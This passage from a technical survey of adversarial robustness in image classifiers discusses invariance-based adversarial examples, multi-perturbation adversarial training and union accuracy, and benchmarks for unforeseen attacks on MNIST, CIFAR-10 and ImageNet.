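- **L0:** It grouped the pixels that differed substantially between the two images and tried copying different combinations of groups. A GAN helped to pick a convincing result. Successful images changed 25.9 pixels on average.
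- **L∞:** It moved every pixel towards its value in the other image, by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. At a budget of 0.4, a person can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a digit other than the original, regardless of any classifier's output.

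| Change | By algorithm | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | – |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

(The L0 figure may be too high. The paper also counts 34 images that kept their label and 18 without agreement, which leaves only 48 of the 100, the number given in the 2019 paper's text.)

The next table covers images whose most common human label had changed. It shows how often each network gave the new label, alongside the network's robust accuracy under ordinary pixel attacks. Binary-ABS is a defence that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image.

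| Network | Robust accuracy, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement, L0 | Agreement, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement, L∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD-trained, L∞ 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD-trained, L2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The defended networks agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. Agreement was lower for changes of size 0.3 than for changes of size 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to alter a network's prediction, even when it alters what people see.

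Not all these errors follow from the proof. The undefended network was wrong on two-thirds of the images at 0.3, and the L2-trained network also did badly even though it had almost no robustness at that budget. The choice of undefended network also matters. The one in the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L∞ ones, about the same as several defended networks.

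Tramèr and colleagues provided better evidence by training networks with the same architecture at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the budget rose, the networks agreed with people less often.

One certified defence came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test images, its prediction was correct and could not change within an L∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 images altered by algorithm, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees an unchanged prediction even for alterations that change the true label.

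### Smaller budgets and training on both errors

Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than an undefended network. When the budget is small enough that no image in the ball has a different true class, the proof no longer implies any errors. But the altered digits were outside the training ball, so the networks had become insensitive to larger changes than their training required.

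MNIST is also unusual because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a classifier can ignore large changes in brightness and still recognise ordinary digits. Turning every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5 removes most smaller changes, but it can also make a 1 identical to an altered version that people read as a 4. The team chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large Lp budgets. The effect may differ in size on photographs.

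When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST network on examples of both kinds of error. They made 500 invariance-based examples with the algorithm and had ten people label them. They tested the network on 100 digits altered by hand and 100 altered by PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.3.

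| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both together restored some of the accuracy on invariance-based examples that was lost in PGD training, but lowered accuracy under PGD by about ten points. With only 100 test images of each kind, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about ten points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

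People had to supply the labels, because when the team further trained the ordinary network with the algorithm's own labels, the network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

### Evidence from photographs

Some changes to a photograph clearly alter its class but still fit within a large L2 budget. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Any L2 budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. This problem affects any dataset with small objects, because covering one up changes few pixels.

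In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) show a CIFAR-10 image of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an L∞ change of 16/255. Raising the perturbation limit in PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to training images that no longer match their labels, although larger changes could also make training harder for other reasons.

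Near the full budget, their own method alternates between two kinds of heavily altered training image. For images that LPIPS measures as close to the original, the network learns to keep its prediction for the original. For the others, it learns a mixture of its predictions for the original and for an altered version that may have changed even more. They report better robustness at both budgets, but the training uses the network's own predictions instead of people's labels, so it can include the network's mistakes.

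Addepalli and colleagues assume that changes of up to 8/255 never alter the label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives evidence against this. Its CIFAR-10 network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images attacked at 8/255, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the misclassified images, and their answers suggested that 727 no longer showed a clear object of the original class. Removing those 727 would raise robust accuracy to 79.5%.

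That correction could be too generous. The study assumed that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, but any invariance-based errors would be among those images, because the network kept their original labels.

The more recent *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tests larger changes, altering CIFAR-10 images by at least a set L2 distance while keeping a network's prediction correct. At a distance of 16, about nine times the largest L2 distance that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, five people recognised only 8% of the images, compared with 85% of the originals. The network still gave the original label every time, and adversarial training didn't prevent this. But people mostly answered "cannot tell", so these images don't meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition, which requires a new class.

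In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people classified images from 12 ImageNet categories after changes that barely affected a network's outputs. Even when the network had been trained to resist L2 changes, these changes often affected the responses of people and other networks.

Classifiers of photographs therefore ignore changes that people notice, and even the usual CIFAR-10 budget probably allows some images with no clear correct label. None of these experiments tests the main MNIST finding on photographs. Such a test would change pictures from one recognisable class to another within a budget and compare robust and undefended networks on them.

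### Checking whether a budget is too large

A tester can check a budget before using it for training or evaluation:

1. Choose at least 100 originals that people label reliably, spread across the classes. Include classes that look alike, because Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of classes easier to confuse than others.
2. For each original, search the dataset for the nearest image of another class, after small rotations and shifts that keep its label. If that image is within the budget, the budget is already too large for that original.
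3. Try to change the class of the remaining originals within the budget, both by algorithm and by hand. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues suggest using a network with some robustness to guide the changes, since its gradients can produce recognisable features of another class.
4. Mix the results with unaltered images and ask people to name what each one shows, with an option for "no clear class". Set the level of agreement that counts as a changed label beforehand, such as 70%.
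5. Run the classifier on the images whose labels changed, and count how often it gives the new label. Do the same for an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, to see how much of the error comes from the robust training.
6. If any labels changed, lower the budget and repeat the test. If only a few classes are affected, give those classes a smaller budget.

A budget may still be unsafe even if a method finds no changed labels among 100 images. The same method might still change the labels of up to 3% of images, at 95% confidence, and a better method could find more, as editing by hand did on MNIST at a budget of 0.4.

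## Training against several perturbation types at once

Training a classifier on one kind of change doesn't reliably make it resist another. Training on L∞ noise gave little or no protection against rotations, and training on ReColorAdv gave very little against pixel noise. The obvious remedy is to train on several kinds together. Testers then have to assume that the attacker will use whichever kind works on a given image.

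### Union accuracy

Union accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set. To measure it, the tester has to record each attack's result on each image.

Suppose a model is 60% accurate under one attack and 50% under another, on the same 100 images. The first attack causes 40 errors and the second causes 50. If the 40 images are all among the 50, union accuracy is 50%. If the two groups don't overlap, 90 images fail under at least one attack, and union accuracy is 10%. The average of the two accuracies is 55% either way. More attacks widen the range, and ten attacks that each leave 90% accuracy could together reduce union accuracy to zero.

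In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) report a CIFAR-10 network that was 65.7% accurate under L∞ attacks and 62.5% accurate under L1 attacks. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under both attacks, could have been anywhere from 28.2% to 62.5%. They measured 61.1%, so mostly the same images withstood both attacks. They suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

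Adding an attack to the set can lower union accuracy but never raise it, so two union accuracies are comparable only if they were measured with the same attacks and budgets.

### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh tried two training rules. The first trains on whichever attack hurts each image most:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    for each attack k in the set:
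        x_k    = attack_k(model, x, y)
        loss_k = loss(model, x_k, y)      # one value per image
    for each image, keep the x_k with the highest loss_k
    update the model on the images kept
```

The second rule keeps all the altered copies and trains on their average loss. Both rules run every attack on every image, so the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The second rule also needs more memory, and the team had to halve the batch size to use it on CIFAR-10.

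They trained on two sets of attacks. The first combined L∞ noise of up to 4/255 with L1 noise of up to 2000/255, or about 7.8. The second combined the same L∞ noise with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, and tested with the full grid search. The table shows union accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | L∞ and L1 | L∞ and rotation-translation |
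|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On L∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| On the other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Average of both | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Worst of both | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Joint training clearly helped, especially when one attack was spatial. The two joint rules differed by less than two points on 1,000 test images, a gap that could be due to chance.

In 2021, Sun and colleagues proposed a different way to balance the goals. They look for a Pareto-optimal network, one where no kind of accuracy can improve without another getting worse. Such a network doesn't necessarily have the best union accuracy. A network with accuracies of 70% and 30% under two attacks and another with 55% and 50% can both be Pareto-optimal, but the first can't have a union accuracy above 30%.

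### One search across several norms

The worst-attack rule runs a separate search for each type of perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) combines these searches into one, called multi steepest descent.

The steepest step is the change of a fixed size that should raise the loss most, and it depends on how one measures size. Under L∞, it changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. Under L2, it follows the gradient. Under L1, it puts the whole change on the single value with the largest gradient. (That makes plain L1 search very slow, so Tramèr and Boneh designed an L1 attack that changes between 0.5% and 20% of the values at a time during training.)

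At each iteration, multi steepest descent starts from the current altered image and does the following:

1. Take the steepest step for each norm, and project each result back into that norm's ball.
2. Compute the loss for each of these candidates.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and start the next iteration from it.

The search can therefore switch norms between iterations, for example taking an L∞ step, then an L1 step, then an L2 step. All the norms share one gradient per iteration, so 50 iterations with three norms take 50 gradients and 150 loss calculations. Three separate 50-iteration searches would need 150 gradients. The method requires a steepest step and a projection for every perturbation type, so it doesn't extend directly to a grid search over rotations.

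On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, Maini and colleagues report a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the earlier rules. On MNIST, with budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10, they report 58.4%, compared with at most 42.1% for other methods. But Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4% for the worst-attack rule at the same MNIST budgets, so the gain on MNIST may be closer to 6 points than 16.

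### Fine-tuning on the extreme norms

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single Lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, take a network that is already robust to one norm and fine-tune it on only L1 and L∞ attacks. They leave out L2 attacks when the L2 ball fits inside the set of all mixtures of allowed L1 and L∞ changes. If a classifier is almost linear near an image and resists both L1 and L∞ changes, it also resists their mixtures. The set contains every L2 change smaller than √(ε₁ · ε∞), which is about 0.61 for L1 and L∞ budgets of 12 and 8/255, so it covers the common L2 budget of 0.5.

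Each batch gets just one attack:

```
start from a model that is robust to one Lp norm
for each epoch:
    reset the running error rates err_1 and err_inf
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        p    = err_1 / (err_1 + err_inf)
        norm = L1 with probability p, otherwise L-infinity
        x_adv = attack(model, x, y, norm)
        update the running error rate for that norm
        update the model on x_adv
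```

If the model errs on 60% of images under L1 attacks and 40% under L∞ attacks, it trains on L1 in 60% of batches. The errors come from attacks that training runs anyway, so the method costs no more per batch than training on one norm. Croce and Hein fine-tuned on ImageNet for as little as one epoch. (The error rates need starting values after each reset, such as 50% each.)

Fine-tuning on a new norm can erase some of the robustness the network already had. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, add a loss term to limit this. They attack each image under both norms and compare the two sets of class probabilities, p under the old norm and q under the new one:

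KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The term is zero when the two sets match. If the model gives the correct class 80% under the old attack and 50% under the new one, and the rest goes to one other class, the term is about 0.19. Training lowers it by moving q towards p. The term applies only to a subset of images, since copying wrong predictions would not help.

RAMP also uses gradient projection, which keeps the part of one training update that agrees with another. The paper reports that RAMP maintained 14% more union robustness than Croce and Hein's method and 28% more than fine-tuning on L1 alone.

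### What the unions contain

Most of these results cover only Lp balls. The table lists the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each set of attacks so far.

| Training | Attacks and budgets | Kind of union | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of both (Tramèr and Boneh) | L∞ 4/255, L1 2000/255 | Lp only | 61.1% |
| Steepest step (Maini and colleagues) | L∞ 0.03, L2 0.5, L1 12 | Lp only | 47.0% |
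| Worst of both (Tramèr and Boneh) | L∞ 4/255, 30 degrees, 3 pixels | Adds spatial changes | 65.7% |

The 47.0% result uses an L∞ budget nearly twice as large as the 61.1% result's, an L1 budget about 50% larger, and a third norm, so the lower number doesn't make it a worse result.

Accuracy was even lower against Laidlaw and colleagues' unions of attacks, which also include flow and colour attacks. Perceptual adversarial training had the highest accuracy on both datasets, with 27.8% on CIFAR-10 and 32.5% on ImageNet-100, where the L∞ budget was 4/255.

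### Perturbation types that exclude each other

Joint training costs some accuracy under each attack. Tramèr and Boneh asked whether this is a fault in the training or a limit that no classifier can escape. They call two types of change mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than guessing on average across the two. (Their general formula sets the threshold at an error of one divided by the number of classes, which matches guessing only when there are two classes.)

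They prove that such pairs exist for an artificial task. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d are drawn from normal distributions with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d.

If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η is 0.03. Each small feature is almost useless alone, but their sum has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move the mean of every small feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes their sum point to the wrong class. That change has an L1 norm of 600, so an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can't make it, but can flip x₀, which the L∞ attacker can barely move.

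A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists L∞ attacks and fails under L1 attacks, and one that relies on the sum does the opposite. No combination of the two can help. If the L∞ attacker starts from an input of class +1, the result has the x₀ of class +1 and the small features of class −1. If the L1 attacker starts from an input of class −1 and flips x₀, the result looks exactly the same. The correct labels differ, so any prediction is wrong for one of them. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, so its union accuracy can't exceed 50%.

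A second theorem covers L∞ noise and rotations. The features now sit on a grid, x₀ is a noisy version of the label, and a small rotation or shift can move x₀ to any of N positions. A classifier that depends on x₀ is vulnerable to these movements, while one that ignores x₀ is vulnerable to L∞ noise. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Shifts of up to 3 pixels each way give N = 49, but the theorem doesn't specify the term's constant factor, so it gives no numerical bound for that case.

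On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh got union accuracies of 61.1% for L∞ with L1 and 65.7% for L∞ with rotations, far above the near-chance accuracy expected if photographs behaved like the toy task. Networks trained on a single attack set a rough ceiling, since a jointly trained network is unlikely to beat them on that attack. The ceiling was 66.2% for L∞ with L1 and 71.0% for L∞ with rotations, so joint training lost about five points in each case. The jointly trained networks also reached 100% accuracy on their training images, which suggests that the difficulty was in generalising to new images. But the L∞ budget was 4/255, half the usual one, and larger budgets could produce a sharper conflict.

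The results on MNIST were closer to the theory. The best network had a union accuracy of 52.4% under L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, while networks trained against a single attack type reached at least 71.8% under that type. Part of this gap came from gradient masking, in which a network blocks gradient-based attacks without being robust. Networks trained on L∞ perturbations learned to ignore any pixel value below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so small changes to them had no effect on the loss, and the gradient gave L1 and L2 attacks no information about which of these pixels to brighten.

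The network trained only on L∞ noise shows how misleading this can be, with 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD but 14.0% under an attack that uses only the predicted class. Measurements of union accuracy should include at least one attack that uses only the predicted class for each norm.

### Attacks that mix two types

An attacker may also combine two changes in one image. Tramèr and Boneh had the mixed attacker split a single budget, with a share β for the first type of change and 1 − β for the second. With β = 0.5, for example, the attacker may rotate an image by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels, and then add L∞ noise of up to 2/255. Engstrom and colleagues had allowed both changes at full strength, which is a larger threat model.

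Against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of Lp noise is no stronger than using the more effective kind alone. If the full L∞ budget lowers the correct class's score by 4 and the full L1 budget lowers it by 6, half of each lowers it by 5. The effect of a rotation isn't proportional to the budget used, and on the toy task Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing rotations with L∞ noise is stronger than choosing between the two, even against a linear classifier.

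Their networks, trained with the worst-attack rule, followed the same pattern:

| Dataset and attacks | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |

### Choosing among 21 attacks

Running every attack on every image becomes impractical as the number of attacks grows. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tune on 21 attacks but run only one per batch. Three are Lp attacks, and the other 18, which they call semantic, include elastic deformation, hue shifts, blur, artificial snow and the perceptual attack PPGD.

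They treat the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines must try each one often enough to learn what it pays, but also wants to play the best ones. Here, each attack is a machine, and its reward combines how fast the loss under that attack has been falling with an estimate of how training on it affects the loss under the other attacks. If the loss under L2 attacks falls from 2.0 to 1.6 after three batches of snow and one of blur, snow gets three-quarters of the credit and blur one quarter. This estimate is crude, because blur gets credit even if the blur batch raised the loss.

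The chance of choosing attack v is proportional to its weight times

exp(α · Rᵥ) + √(2 · log N / Nᵥ)

where Rᵥ is the reward, N is the number of choices so far and Nᵥ is how often the method has chosen v. The second term favours attacks it has rarely tried.

Before designing the method, Wang and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ noise, fine-tuned it on one attack after another for three epochs each, and measured how robustness to the others changed. Lp training improved robustness to most semantic attacks, while training on most semantic attacks reduced Lp robustness. Training on Gabor noise, a striped pattern, was an exception and improved robustness to several attack families, including Lp attacks. L2 training made the network less robust to L∞ attacks.

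The asymmetry partly reflects the starting point, since a network already trained on L∞ noise can lose Lp robustness and has much more room to improve against other attacks. The order of the attacks may also matter, because each round started from the network the previous round produced. Training on one attack even lowered robustness to that same attack, which suggests that three epochs gave unstable results. Repeating the test with a fresh copy of a normally trained network for each attack would separate these effects.

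The next table gives the weighted average of robust accuracy across attacks after fine-tuning. "Gradient projection" removes the conflicting parts of the attacks' gradients.

| Method | Attacks per batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 | 51.4% | 27.5% | 55.9% | 40 minutes |
| Croce and Hein's rule | 1 | 51.5% | 27.6% | 56.3% | 40 minutes |
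| Bandit | 1 | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.8% | 40 minutes |
| Average of all | 21 | 51.5% | 27.4% | 56.3% | 13 hours |
| Gradient projection | 21 | 52.1% | 28.1% | 57.6% | 13 hours |

The bandit saves a lot of time because it runs only one attack per batch, but choosing that attack at random saves just as much. The bandit beat random choice by about half a point or less on the two CIFAR datasets, which is within the variation between runs, and by about two points on SVHN.

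None of these figures is a union accuracy, and an average of 52% over 21 attacks is compatible with a union accuracy of zero. The average also depends on how strong the team made each attack. They adjusted the semantic attacks until most left the original CIFAR-10 network between 20% and 60% accurate.

The strength of the tests is also unclear. Wang and colleagues say they measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, but AutoAttack contains only pixel attacks. They don't explain how they ran snow, blur or hue shifts at test time, or whether they searched more thoroughly for those attacks than in training.

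### Sending each image to its own expert

Xie and colleagues argue that the problem is using a single set of parameters. Suppose that keeping a certain margin requires the loss gradient g at an image to satisfy 3g₁ + 4g₂ ≥ 20. The shortest such gradient is (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. If the first axis is a direction of colour change, a classifier that ignores colour must have g₁ = 0, so its shortest gradient is (0, 5), which has length 5. A longer gradient means that pixel noise of a given size changes the loss more. They prove a general version for small changes. It implies that ignoring colour completely reduces Lp robustness, which is a weaker claim than that the two kinds of robustness are mutually exclusive.

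Their method, TaFD, is meant to avoid the conflict by giving different attacks different parameters. Pixel noise mostly alters fine detail, whereas recolouring alters broad areas. A Fourier transform separates the two by splitting an image into coarse and fine patterns. During training, TaFD groups the known attacks by how they change these patterns, and a small network learns to recognise the group from the image alone. At several layers, the classifier filters the image's features and sends them through that group's own parameters, called an expert, alongside a path that all images share. The default is six groups and the main test used seven attacks, so few attacks had to share an expert.

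The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-34 trained on five attacks. GPGD searches the codes of a generative model. The last column gives the lowest of the five accuracies, which union accuracy can't exceed.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | ACE | stAdv | GPGD | Average | Limit on union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all | 92.1% | 19.5% | 50.7% | 59.8% | 40.6% | 69.0% | 47.9% | 19.5% |
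| RAMP | 94.0% | 19.6% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 36.4% | 60.3% | 40.1% | 19.6% |
| TaFD | 93.5% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 67.5% | 41.1% | 75.3% | 53.6% | 33.3% |

TaFD had the best average, but Xie and colleagues don't report union accuracy, which could be anywhere from 0% to 33.3%. The advertised gain of about 11 points is their largest in any setting. In one test on small ImageNet photographs, TaFD averaged about two points below an earlier method.

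The tests were also uneven because the L∞ and L2 attacks took 100 steps, while the others kept their training settings, typically 10 steps. ReColorAdv was still lowering accuracy after 100 steps in Laidlaw and Feizi's test, so the colour and flow accuracies here are probably too high.

Routing is an all-or-nothing choice of expert and has no gradient, so the attacks used a smooth substitute to compute one. Xie and colleagues also tried an attack that fooled the routing network and the classifier together. It often sent images to the wrong expert, but accuracy never fell below its level under the standard attack. They explain that disguising a change weakens it, and that the two goals conflict during the search. The second problem is a limitation of the search method, and a better method might not have it.

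A more demanding test would attack each expert in turn, look for an image that the router sends to that expert, and count the original image as correctly classified only if every attempt fails. It should include mixtures of noise and recolouring, which may not resemble any of the groups the router has learned. Tramèr and Boneh warned in 2019 that combining two classifiers, each robust to one type of change, can produce a system that is robust to neither.

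## Testing against attack types absent from training

Training can make a network more robust to the attack it trained on but less robust to others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on L∞ noise and scored them on a scale where 100 means doing as well as a network trained on the test attack. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the score against L∞ noise from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average score against six other attacks from 42.3 to 37.5.

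Attackers can use types of attack that a developer didn't prepare for. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

### Keeping test attacks out of every decision

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines a developer's "knowledge set" as the attacks the developer may use to choose a model. Choosing a model includes tuning its settings and deciding when to stop training. If a developer trains only on L∞ noise but keeps the version that does best against artificial snow, snow no longer counts as an unseen attack.

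A tester needs separate attacks for training, tuning and the final test. If the developer changes the model because of the final results, the next test needs new attacks.

Attacks with different names can be very similar. The elastic attack in several benchmarks, for example, is a smoothed version of stAdv, so training on stAdv already exposes a network to something close to it. Holding out whole families of attacks, such as all deformations or all colour changes, is safer.

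### Eight optimised attacks

The revised version of Kang and colleagues' paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), has the same title and tests models released as late as 2023. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses eight attacks for the final test and leaves eleven others for tuning. Each attack builds an image

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where A is a fixed procedure, such as drawing snow, and δ holds the numbers the attacker may adjust. White-box PGD searches for the most harmful δ.

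| Attack | What δ controls | Medium budget |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Values in the image's JPEG encoding | L∞, 3/255 |
| Elastic | A flow field, which the attack then smooths | L2, 0.25 |
| Snow | The intensity of each snowflake | L2, 15 |
| Gabor | The sparse values behind a striped noise pattern | L∞, 0.04 |
| Kaleidoscope | The colours of overlaid polygons and the lightness of their borders | L∞, 0.1 |
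| Glitch | Shifts of the colour channels within horizontal bands | L∞, 0.05 |
| Pixel | How strongly each block of pixels blurs into one colour | L2, 5 |
| Wood | The inputs to a pattern of concentric waves | L∞, 0.05 |

The budgets limit δ, not the change in pixel values, and δ represents a different quantity in each row. A budget of 0.1 for kaleidoscope therefore does not mean the attack is twice as severe as wood at 0.05.

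Optimising δ can reverse the ranking of two networks. With random values of δ, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy over the attacks and an L2-trained one averaged 43.2%. With optimised values, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 1.6% and the L2-trained network's to 13.9%. A test with random snow and noise would have ranked the ordinary network higher, although it is weaker against an attacker.

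Random search worked well for rotations and shifts, which have only three parameters, but it is much weaker than gradient search here. In one comparison, random search with 1,000 tries per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

### Setting the severity

Testing an attack at only one budget can give misleading results. Kang and colleagues found that a network trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist small elastic deformations but failed against larger ones. They therefore tested each attack at six budgets, chosen using networks trained against that attack. At the smallest budget, such a network was almost as accurate under attack as an ordinary network was on unaltered images. At the largest, its accuracy fell below 25% or the images began to confuse people.

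The score for an attack is 100 times the tested network's total accuracy over the six budgets, divided by the best total that training on the attack achieved. If the tested network's accuracies add up to 210 and the best ones to 420, the score is 50.

Kaufmann and colleagues set a low, medium and high budget for each attack, and tested the medium one on human raters. Four raters labelled each image. The majority chose the correct class for 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. The figure was unusually low for the Glitch attack, at 80.2%, with another 16.0% of images marked as corrupted or ambiguous, so a tester may want to lower the budget for Glitch. The instructions told raters that one of the listed classes was present, which made the task easier than naming an object unaided.

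The benchmark is named ImageNet-UA in both versions of the paper, but scores from the two versions are not comparable. The older metric averages relative scores over six attacks on 100 classes. The newer metric, UA2, averages plain accuracies over eight attacks, usually on all 1,000 classes.

### DINOv2's doubtful lead

The table shows UA2 at the medium budgets. The last column gives the lowest of the eight accuracies, which union accuracy can't exceed.

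| Model | Unaltered | L∞ PGD, 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
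| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

DINOv2 ranked first without any adversarial training, but a weak attack may explain its lead. Under PGD with L∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, its accuracy was 16.7%, 15.3% and 14.4%, while the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9% over the same range. DINOv2's accuracy barely dropped as the budget quadrupled, probably because PGD's search for adversarial examples got stuck.

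AutoAttack's stronger searches confirmed the problem, reducing DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% at all three budgets. At 4/255, they lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also reports that DINOv2's robustness was neither consistently high nor low.

The eight benchmark attacks also use plain PGD, so DINOv2's measured accuracy under them may be much too high. Since δ has an Lp budget, a tester could run AutoAttack's stronger search on δ instead of on pixels.

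Another check is to attack the model with images made against a different network. If these images lower accuracy more than a direct attack does, the direct attack is failing. Images made against an adversarially trained Swin transformer lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy to 37.0%, compared with 56.4% for random values of δ and 13.2% for a direct attack.

### Two summary scores

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 models on nine attack types at 20 budgets each. The types were three Lp norms, stAdv, ReColorAdv, elastic deformation, two JPEG attacks and attacks bounded by LPIPS. They accepted only models with nonzero gradients, but this rule would not have revealed the problem with DINOv2, because PGD still found many errors using that model's gradients.

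The competitiveness ratio is 100 times a model's accuracy under an attack, divided by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. Suppose a model scores 45% under recolouring and 5% under stAdv, and the ResNet-18s trained on those attacks score 60% and 50%. The ratios are 75 and 10, so the average is 42.5 and the worst case is 10.

A network trained on three Lp norms with extra data had the highest average ratio on the leaderboard, 67.8. The highest worst-case ratio was 3.3, so every model had at least one attack under which it was less accurate than random guessing. Deformations were the hardest attacks to resist, and no model averaged more than 38.5 against elastic attacks or 50.4 against stAdv.

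The other score, the stability constant, is meant to show whether accuracy changes sharply between attacks of similar difficulty. It compares each known attack with other attacks whose difficulty, measured by the ResNet-18's error rate, is within three points. For each pair, the difference in accuracy is divided by the difference in difficulty. The score is the largest of these ratios, and lower is better.

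This score is hard to interpret. A 40-point accuracy gap between attacks that differ in difficulty by 0.01 points gives 4,000, so attacks of nearly equal difficulty can dominate the score. Counting more attacks as known also adds pairs, which can raise a given network's score but never lower it, so the score is a poor way to compare models that trained on different numbers of attacks. Among the leading entries, it ranged from 1.75 for a network trained on no attacks to 5,823 for one trained on attacks inside an LPIPS ball.

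### Larger models, more data and pretraining

Among networks without adversarial training, larger ones generally did better on UA2, with diminishing returns. ConvNeXt-V2 networks with about 29, 89 and 198 million parameters scored 9.8%, 14.9% and 19.1%. The corresponding ConvNeXt-V1 networks scored 5.1%, 9.7% and 10.6%. ConvNeXt-V2 adds both self-supervised pretraining and a new type of layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

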